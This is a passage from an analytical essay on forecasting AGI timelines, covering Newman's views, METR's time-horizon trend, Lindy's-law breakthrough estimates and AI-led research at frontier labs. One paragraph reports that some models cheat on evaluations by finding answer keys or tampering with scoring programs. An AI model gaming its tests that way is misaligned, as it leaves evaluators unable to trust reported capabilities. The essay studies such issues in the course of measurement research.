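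The ladder shows the direction more clearly than the ocean does, because it defines what counts as a step up. But it doesn't show how many rungs remain or how long each will take. The recent rungs came quickly. Decades passed between the first programmable computers and the widespread use of machine learning, but only about four years between the first large pretrained language models and ChatGPT. At that pace, researchers could climb several unseen rungs in a decade.

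Narayanan and Kapoor are less interested than Newman in when anyone will reach AGI. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they don't consider AGI a clear or actionable threshold, and they expect AI's effects to depend on its gradual spread. Others dispute how far away their view puts AGI. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. A system that could do that would be AGI or something close to it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project reject Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that strict "speed limits" apply to AI progress.

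### What Newman has written since

By August 2025 Newman found the gaps harder to name. "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why," he wrote in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. He suggested memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but admitted that all of these were debatable, since ChatGPT already had a form of memory. He remembered the films at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year he marvelled at how real they looked, and a year later he laughed at the same characters' cartoonish hair, because he had since seen a new algorithm make hair move more realistically. He thinks people similarly can't see what an AI model lacks until a better one comes out.

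That autumn he gave a more detailed reason to think general AI is a long way off. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published by Second Thoughts, he compared two of his own software projects. Writely took about one person-year to launch, and he and his two colleagues could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a system for analysing large amounts of log data, took about 100 person-years. It required him to review a month of faults to find the one change that would prevent a whole category of them, and to help plan a change of strategy that took several years to carry out. He wrote that his younger self could never have managed this, and concluded that an AI able to complete one-year projects would still struggle with much larger ones.

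He then tried to turn this into a date. AI models could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about two hours, and the research organisation METR had found that the length of task they could complete at that rate doubled roughly every seven months. At 2,000 working hours a year, 100 person-years is 200,000 hours. That is 100,000 times as long as two hours, or between 16 and 17 doublings. This put the date around the start of 2035, or in the early 2030s if the doubling time had shrunk to four months. He allowed more time for AI to become reliable, and warned that the estimate rested on "the slender reed of a single graph".

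Progress since then has been fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least three doublings beyond Newman's starting point. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, however. If the goal is 100 person-years, more than 13 doublings would remain. A reader who does LLM research disputed that goal, saying that a typical research project takes three or four months. He thought AI could automate medium-sized projects by 2028.

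Newman's confidence was already "shaken, but not yet broken" in *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025), dated 19 November 2025. *Hyperproductivity* described programmers who had AI agents do their work while they used other agents to improve their tools. The programmers reported astonishing gains that grew from week to week. Newman suspected that they were choosing tasks that suited the agents, and noted that all the projects he knew of were new and small.

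In April 2026 he discussed his doubts in The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*. He still thought the models were amazing and AGI was far off, but "far" might now mean only about five years. He found it frustratingly hard to give good examples of what AI couldn't do, which made him worry that he was wrong.

In 2023 Newman had estimated the remaining time in "decades". According to the progress paradox, the remaining distance should look longer as work advances, but his own estimate became much shorter in less than three years. He is only one forecaster, and neither figure was precise. Still, what he learned over those years seems to have made general AI look closer to him.

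His examples have a mixed record. In 2023 he thought LLMs succeeded only at tasks that took a few minutes and needed no revision, which is no longer true of coding agents. In August 2025 he cited the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 puzzles as evidence that models were poor at learning from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with context-management features designed by OpenAI. The five tasks in his 2024 essay are harder to judge because none has an agreed test.

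### Access, bodies and intelligence

In reply to the 2024 essay, a reader of Second Thoughts wrote that most of those five tasks had little to do with intelligence. The reader thought an AI with access to a team's emails and chat history could probably work out why the team was struggling, and one with years of messages and photographs could probably reminisce with the friend. The reader also thought a screen and some hidden cameras might be enough for an AI to run a classroom, though "it might not go great".

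This is a good objection to the list, because a person locked out of the office couldn't troubleshoot the team either. The objection is weaker for the novel, which requires no body or private records. The reader was also only guessing about how well an AI would do with the right access.

People have since tried giving AI more access. Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviews several of these experiments in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. They include simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organizes live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. Wiblin concludes that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks. This supports Newman, since the managers struggled despite having a good deal of access, but it doesn't show that the difficulty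 will last. Wiblin lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

### What would count against the view

Newman has made at least one claim that events could contradict fairly soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and he wrote in 2025 that this couldn't happen without a major breakthrough. To prove him wrong, the system would have to carry out larger research projects by itself, across a range of subjects and at a competitive cost. A single impressive discovery wouldn't be enough. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI kept the 2028 target and claimed to have reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had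 still needed human intervention.

Even an automated AI researcher might still be far from general AI. In the 2026 interview, Newman asked whether systems that become superhuman at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, could then easily manage a team, teach a class or plan a business strategy. If they could, without special training for each task, that would be strong evidence that the remaining distance to general AI is small.

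One success at such a task wouldn't be enough. In Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Newman discusses Racter, a simple program credited with writing a book that people found interesting only because a computer had written it. In a better test, people outside AI research would list ordinary tasks from their own work that no developer had trained for. The testers would give the AI the same records, tools and time as a new employee, have people in each job judge the results, and repeat this every year with new tasks. If AI systems did well on most of each new list at the first attempt, Newman's view would become hard to defend. If every list exposed another kind of failure that nobody had thought of, *k* would be high and he would have good reason to expect general AI to be far away.

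## The view that measured trends can give a date

Newman estimated a date from a single graph but warned readers not to trust it much. Other forecasters trust such graphs far more. They use trend extrapolation, which extends a measured series into the future to estimate when it will reach a chosen threshold. They think a long, regular series is better evidence than anyone's intuition about what general AI still requires.

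### The case for straight lines

Amodei thought his date of 2026 or 2027 looked plausible "if you just eyeball the rate" of progress. Second Thoughts quotes him as saying that "we are rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers". On this view, anyone who expects progress to stop has to say what will stop it.

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it plausible that AI models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". His lines showed growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school pupil, and expected a similar jump in the four years after GPT-4. Although the growth in computing power had been measured, the comparison with schoolchildren was his own judgement.

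METR's time horizon avoids this problem because it measures tasks by how long they take people. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The essayist Nathan Witkin quotes and disputes this claim in *Against the METR graph*.

METR's records also contain some evidence for trusting the trend over intuition. Its researchers reviewed failed attempts by two OpenAI models and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, released about a year later, did so in 2 of 32. A critic in 2023 could reasonably have said that LLMs couldn't notice their own mistakes. Developers largely fixed that weakness, and a forecaster extending the trend would not have needed to know how they would do it.

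The trend therefore includes the effects of some breakthroughs, including the training approach behind o1, which Newman used as an example of a hidden requirement. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that researchers will keep finding new ideas about as often as before. That assumption is reasonable for a year or two, but it gets weaker the further ahead the forecast reaches.

### How METR builds a time horizon

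*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data between formats, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

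METR then paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

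*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*.

The left side is the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the system has a 67 percent chance at a one-hour task and a 33 percent chance at a four-hour task.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date and draws a straight line through the leading models. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

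A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long a system works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Combining small jobs doesn't lengthen the horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks. The time horizon doubled every 196 days across all models since 2019, every 131 days across those since 2023 and every 89 days across those since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours that February, and METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

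In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The article puts the doubling time in the original plot at four months.

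### From 16 hours to a year of work

If the horizon is *h* now, doubles every *d* months and must reach *H*, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

If *h* is 16 hours and *H* is a work-year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. The table shows how long this threshold and three others would take to reach, counting from the spring of 2026, when METR measured Claude Mythos Preview.

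| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait if doubling takes 89 days | Wait if it takes 4 months | Wait if it takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 25 months | 34 months | 55 months |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 13.6 | 40 months | 54 months | 88 months |

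At the three doubling times, the horizon would reach a work-year around the end of 2027, the summer of 2028 and the start of 2030. The horizon has doubled almost 15 times since GPT-2, so projecting to a work-year extends the series by about half its length. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, also extends METR's line to a work-year, and describes the resulting dates as what happens if the trend continues.

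METR measured the starting point and the doubling time, but the threshold is an assumption. Nobody has shown that a system with a horizon of one work-year would be generally intelligent. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their threshold partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. They also cite an argument that an AI able to do any task better than most experts could in a month would surpass people at founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. But they note that their forecast covers only software tasks.

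Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has cut his requirement from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by 5 to 10 months, depending on the doubling time.

Large disagreements about the threshold can change the date more than disagreements about the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, the wait is 14 months if a work-month is enough and 54 months if general AI requires Newman's 100 person-years, a difference of 40 months. If the threshold is a work-year, the fastest and slowest doubling times give waits that differ by 25 months. If general AI needs an ability that task length doesn't measure, no threshold on this scale will give its date.

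### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected in May 2026 that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar. He thinks the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a graph of tasks completed half the time doesn't address. The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. It was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

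Requiring a higher success rate would shorten the horizon further. If the 50 percent horizon is 16 hours and the 80 percent horizon is four, *β* in METR's curve is 1, and the curve gives a 95 percent horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about 10 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. His model gives a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes, which, like the figure of 10 minutes from METR's curve, is calculated rather than measured.

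METR replies that it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99 percent horizon, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It also notes that the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar. In the 2025 paper, the doubling times were 207 and 204 days. If the two horizons keep growing together, requiring a higher success rate delays the date by a fixed amount. Requiring 80 percent instead of 50 would add two doublings, or eight months at a doubling time of four months, and requiring 99 percent would add 6.6 doublings, or more than two years.

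A 50 percent success rate is also less random than it sounds. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon, which take people 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

The gap between the two horizons depends partly on the curve METR chose. METR (2026) reported in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise recent 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. These changes amount to at most one doubling, so they would move the date by only a few months.

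### Software tasks and other work

Marcus also objects that the graph covers only software. Witkin thinks even the software tasks are so contrived that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including that they involve no other people or agents and that mistakes carry a penalty in few of them.

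METR tried to test how much this matters by scoring tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Systems did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the time horizons differed greatly. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. These results support extrapolating the rate of improvement to other fields, but each field would need its own starting point.

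The human times also depend on how well the person being timed knows the code. When METR used repairs to its own software as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might therefore take an experienced maintainer one to three hours.

Companies have recently released figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight.

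Naam argues from such data that benchmark trends are badly misleading. He calculates that agents' 80 percent horizon, the length of task on which they succeed 80 percent of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

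OpenAI's four success rates suggest why people can read the same progress so differently. If we fit METR's type of curve to them, using the middle of each range of task lengths, the 50 percent horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That rate of one doubling every five months is close to METR's trend. But on the same curves, the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

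This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80 percent estimates lie well outside the range of tasks those numbers cover. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But if the pattern is real, agents are completing many more long tasks while still failing at some short ones, and METR's two horizons don't move together in real work. A forecaster could then expect to see a system soon that succeeds half the time, but would have much less reason to expect a reliable one soon.

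METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. Judgement is also harder to train, because success is often vague or slow to confirm.

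General AI needs judgement as well as coding, so its date depends on whichever necessary ability AI acquires last. Suppose both abilities need seven more doublings, and each doubling takes four months for coding and twelve for judgement. Coding would reach the required level in 28 months and judgement in seven years. A forecast of general AI based only on the coding trend would then be more than four years too early, however regular that trend was.

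### The shape of the curve

Even a perfect measure of how fast AI has progressed can't give a date if the speed changes. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. It didn't use an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing and the early part of such a curve looks exponential. That is a fair reason not to predict a plateau, but the similarity between the curves also means a good exponential fit can't rule one out.

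The AI Futures Project takes seriously the possibility that growth will be faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. If each later doubling takes 10 percent more time, the seven take 38 months. This 17-month gap is larger than the effect of changing the threshold from one year to three, and it grows with every further doubling.

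Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act as agents and automating AI research could speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it. Some acceleration may have already begun. METR found that benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

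The scale itself may also be a problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

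Leading models passed through the easier part of the scale in 2023 and 2024, which could explain some of the fast growth in those years. It can't explain all of the recent growth. METR estimated a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, which is one doubling every three to four months on the harder part of the scale.

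*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested whether errors in the human times could have produced the trend. Allowing for uncertainty in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings. The post's reanalysis couldn't check whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time might be different.

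### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

METR's measurements are least certain for the most capable models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks in January 2026 took people eight hours or more. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote shortly after joining METR that researchers had more often guessed than measured how long people take on long tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or more than three and a half doublings. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's David Rein insisted the measurement was "extremely noisy".

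Kwa and colleagues had argued that such errors have little effect on the trend. If the test contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the slope of the line stays about the same. This argument was stronger when models of very different ability were failing at tasks in the middle of the range. Now a shortage of long tasks affects mainly the newest models, which forecasters rely on to tell whether progress is speeding up. The longer tasks METR added in November should help, provided it can find enough people to do them and time them accurately.

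Some models cheat, and adding more tasks won't solve that problem. An agent might find the answer key or tamper with the program that scores its work. METR has software and human reviewers look for this, but someone still has to decide how to score a cheating attempt. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

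In June 2026 this decision changed METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to more than 270, and METR did not consider the figures robust. At a doubling time of four months, reaching a work-year would take about 30 months from 11 hours but less than 12 months from 270.

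## The view that arrival can be expected without knowing the route

Someone can think METR's graph is too unreliable to give a date and still expect general AI to arrive. People with this view think it's easier to predict that general AI will be built than to predict how, and some now expect AI systems to work out how themselves.

### Easy calls and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a Substack response to the book, quotes their explanation that "we know where almost all paths lead".

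They treat inventions similarly. If the laws of physics allow something, they think it is easy to predict that someone will eventually build it, as people did with aircraft, nuclear weapons and Moon rockets, but hard to predict when.

It is easy to predict that the ice cube will melt because physicists can count the outcomes. When a gram of ice melts in water at 60°C, total entropy rises by about 0.22 joules per kelvin. Dividing this by Boltzmann's constant shows that there are roughly *e* to the power of 1.6 × 10²² times as many molecular arrangements with the ice melted as with it frozen. Nobody can count the paths that AI research might take, let alone show that nearly all of them end in AGI. The Substack response similarly objects that the physics analogy implies the degree of confidence we have in natural laws.

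A prediction that feels easy can also be wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He adds that someone can be overconfident and still turn out to be right.

Ice melts on its own, but a technology needs people to keep working on it and funding it. A crewed landing on Mars is physically possible, but nobody has made one. Predicting that AGI will arrive eventually is also of little use to anyone who has to plan, because "eventually" could mean 2030 or 2300.

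The idea that many paths lead to AGI doesn't depend on a law of physics, however. Suppose researchers try ten routes, each with a 20 percent chance of working within some period. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, even though nobody can say which one will. If there is also a 40 percent chance that all ten lack the same ingredient and fail together, the chance of success drops to 54 percent. Such a shared gap is a real possibility, because critics of LLMs who hold very different theories all report that today's systems cope badly with unfamiliar situations.

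### What brains suggest

The human brain is the best evidence that physics allows general intelligence, and Scott Alexander thinks it also gives a clue about how to reach it. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a human brain is much like an enlarged rat brain. If he was right, evolution reached general intelligence mainly by enlarging something that already worked, and engineers might do the same without understanding why it works.

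Alexander expected learning programs to become general gradually. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn Go, chess and shogi, but not how to invent rockets, because it couldn't practise that by playing against itself. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in a simulated world, and they could play hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag without having trained on those games. Alexander thought later systems would be able to learn almost any skill, then whole careers, and then how to pursue long-term goals. A single LLM can now write, program and complete some tasks that take a person 16 hours, so systems have moved some way in the direction he expected.

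The comparison with rats is complicated because rodent and primate brains scale differently. According to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a rat has about 200 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. She estimated that a rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh about 35 kilograms, because rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons. Primates' neurons stay about the same size, so she describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, so a large number of neurons isn't enough for human-level intelligence.

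Evolution seems to have changed how brains grow in primates before it produced a brain as large as ours. The AI equivalent would be a new paradigm followed by scaling, and nobody knows whether the design of LLMs is more like that of a rat brain or a primate brain.

Some forecasters predict when AGI will arrive by estimating when computers will match the brain's processing power. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude, and that the forecasters assume, without demonstrating, that matching it would produce AGI. A thousandfold error in the estimate moves the date by about four years if the computing power used to train a model grows fivefold a year, but by 20 years if it doubles every two years.

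Alexander admitted that his argument wouldn't convince a jury. His even odds were a prior, the probability a person starts with before weighing detailed evidence. He wouldn't give those odds to faster-than-light travel by 2100, because physics seems to forbid it, or to slower starships, because progress is slow and few people are working on them. AI was advancing quickly, with a lot of money and talent behind it. He thought it would be weird if it reached some point and stopped.

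This is a better reason to expect AGI than physical possibility alone, because it explains why someone would do the work. But the starting probability depends on the date asked about. A 50% chance of AGI by 2060 and a 50% chance by 2160 can both be right only if there is no chance that it arrives between those dates.

### How long until the next paradigm?

Many sceptics say that AGI needs a new paradigm and conclude that it must be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion. He lists the main discoveries behind today's LLMs: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer network design (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length before answering (2024).

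He treats these as branches of an evolutionary tree and considers where AGI's branch might split from that of LLMs. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. He says LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong with LLMs. So he estimates how long it will take to get another breakthrough as large as the transformer, or one as large as deep learning.

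For this he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose the last breakthrough happened *a* years ago and the next will come *T* years from now. If today is a random moment between the two, the fraction of the interval that has already passed, *a*/(*a* + *T*), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait is longer than *t* years when that fraction is below *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

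*P*(*T* > *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a median wait of nine years and a one-in-four chance that the wait is three years or less. The table shows the results for each starting point on Alexander's list that has a definite date.

| Last comparable breakthrough | Age in 2026 | 25 percent chance within | 50 percent chance within | 75 percent chance within |
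|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough like the transformer or deep learning should give that breakthrough a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years. People who expect LLMs alone to be enough often predict AGI in about the same time. This is a good answer to anyone who is sure that needing a new paradigm means a long delay. But the same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the next transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 10 percent chance that it will take more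 than 81, so it doesn't support confidence that AGI is near.

The formula can be tested against past breakthroughs. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, so the formula would have given the same odds as it gives for the transformer now. It would have given a 21 percent chance of waiting at least 34 years for the next breakthrough, which is how long deep learning took to arrive. In 2016, six years after deep learning, it would have given a 14 percent chance of another breakthrough within a year, and the transformer arrived in 2017. The formula was far too optimistic in 1976 and far too pessimistic in 2016, though neither outcome was unlikely enough to discredit it.

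Its answer also depends heavily on which event it counts from. The median wait is two years if the missing idea is only as large as long reasoning, but 59 years if it is as large as the multi-layer perceptron. There is no agreed way to measure the size of an idea that nobody has had yet. Recent advances may also be on the list partly because they're recent, and a historian in 2060 might not rank chatbots alongside deep learning.

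Alexander considers the objection that the easiest discoveries come first. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. But the gaps in his own list from 1967 onward are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. He expects the next gap to be shorter than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems will soon add to it. The short gaps since 2010 give this some support, if the later entries belong on the list.

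A breakthrough as large as the transformer might also not be enough for AGI. If the next one has a 50 percent chance of being enough, the chance of getting the right idea within three years drops from 25 percent to about 12 percent.

AGI might need two breakthroughs, with the search for the second starting only after the first succeeds. The formula can't be applied directly to the second wait, because *a* is zero at the moment of the first discovery, and so is the predicted wait. If we instead give each wait the distribution for *a* = 9, the chance of having both breakthroughs within three years is about 4 percent. That chance reaches 25 percent after 12 years, and the median wait for both is 28 years. If researchers can look for both at once, the chance within three years is 6 percent and the median is about 22 years.

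The long tail of Lindy's law accounts for much of this delay. If breakthroughs instead arrived at a steady average rate of one every nine years, the median wait would be about 6 years for one and 15 for two. Someone who accepts Alexander's method could still think AGI is decades away if, like Newman, they expect that several ideas are missing.

### Picking up where LLMs stop

Alexander also makes the bolder claim that a new paradigm might hardly interrupt progress. He writes that when earlier methods stopped turning extra computing power into better results efficiently, new paradigms let scaling continue. While LLMs keep improving, companies have little reason to risk trying something else. If LLMs stop improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from the same level at about the same rate. He would therefore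 forecast AGI by extending the LLM trend, even if LLMs themselves never reach AGI.

On this view, the driver's road north does stop at a river, but someone builds a bridge there within months, so she never has to turn back.

He has a reasonable argument for a quick recovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they wouldn't have to repeat that work. A company that trusted a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

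One case on his list went differently. A network with more than one layer overcomes the limit that Minsky and Papert proved for simple perceptrons, and Alexander dates the multi-layer perceptron to 1967, two years before their book. Researchers then took 43 years to reach modern deep learning, because they lacked computing power, data and good ways to train large networks. Companies now have the computing power, but they may not have the right data. A system that learns mainly from video, or by acting in the world, can't make much use of a collection of text.

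The claim is also hard to reconcile with a median wait of nine years. Both can be true if somebody finds the new idea while LLMs are still improving. If LLMs stall before anyone has it, the delay could be much longer than a few months, so Alexander's forecast depends on somebody already having the idea by then. Suppose that AGI is seven doublings of the time horizon away and each doubling takes four months. A six-month stall would raise the wait from 28 months to 34, while a nine-year stall would raise it to more than 11 years.

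### Leaving the search to AI

People may not have to find the missing ideas if AI systems can. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's AI research its model Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

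The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the next and highest level, AI identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with nobody involved. Anthropic said none of the work it measured had reached that level. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude led or collaborated closely with people.

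Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

Even if the figure is accurate, it measures a share of the work, not of the progress. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). A person still writes the prompt for work that Claude leads, which usually means choosing the problem, and that may be the hardest part of finding an unknown route.

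Outside researchers have since looked for the effect on progress itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising almost twice as fast as before. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data for the assessment and also interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR ruled out growth in training computing power as the cause, and that its researchers believed AI itself was responsible for much of the acceleration.

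*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, gives the estimate an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so others can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

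AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback has to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, better AI increases research effort, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. Progress accelerates by itself if

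*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

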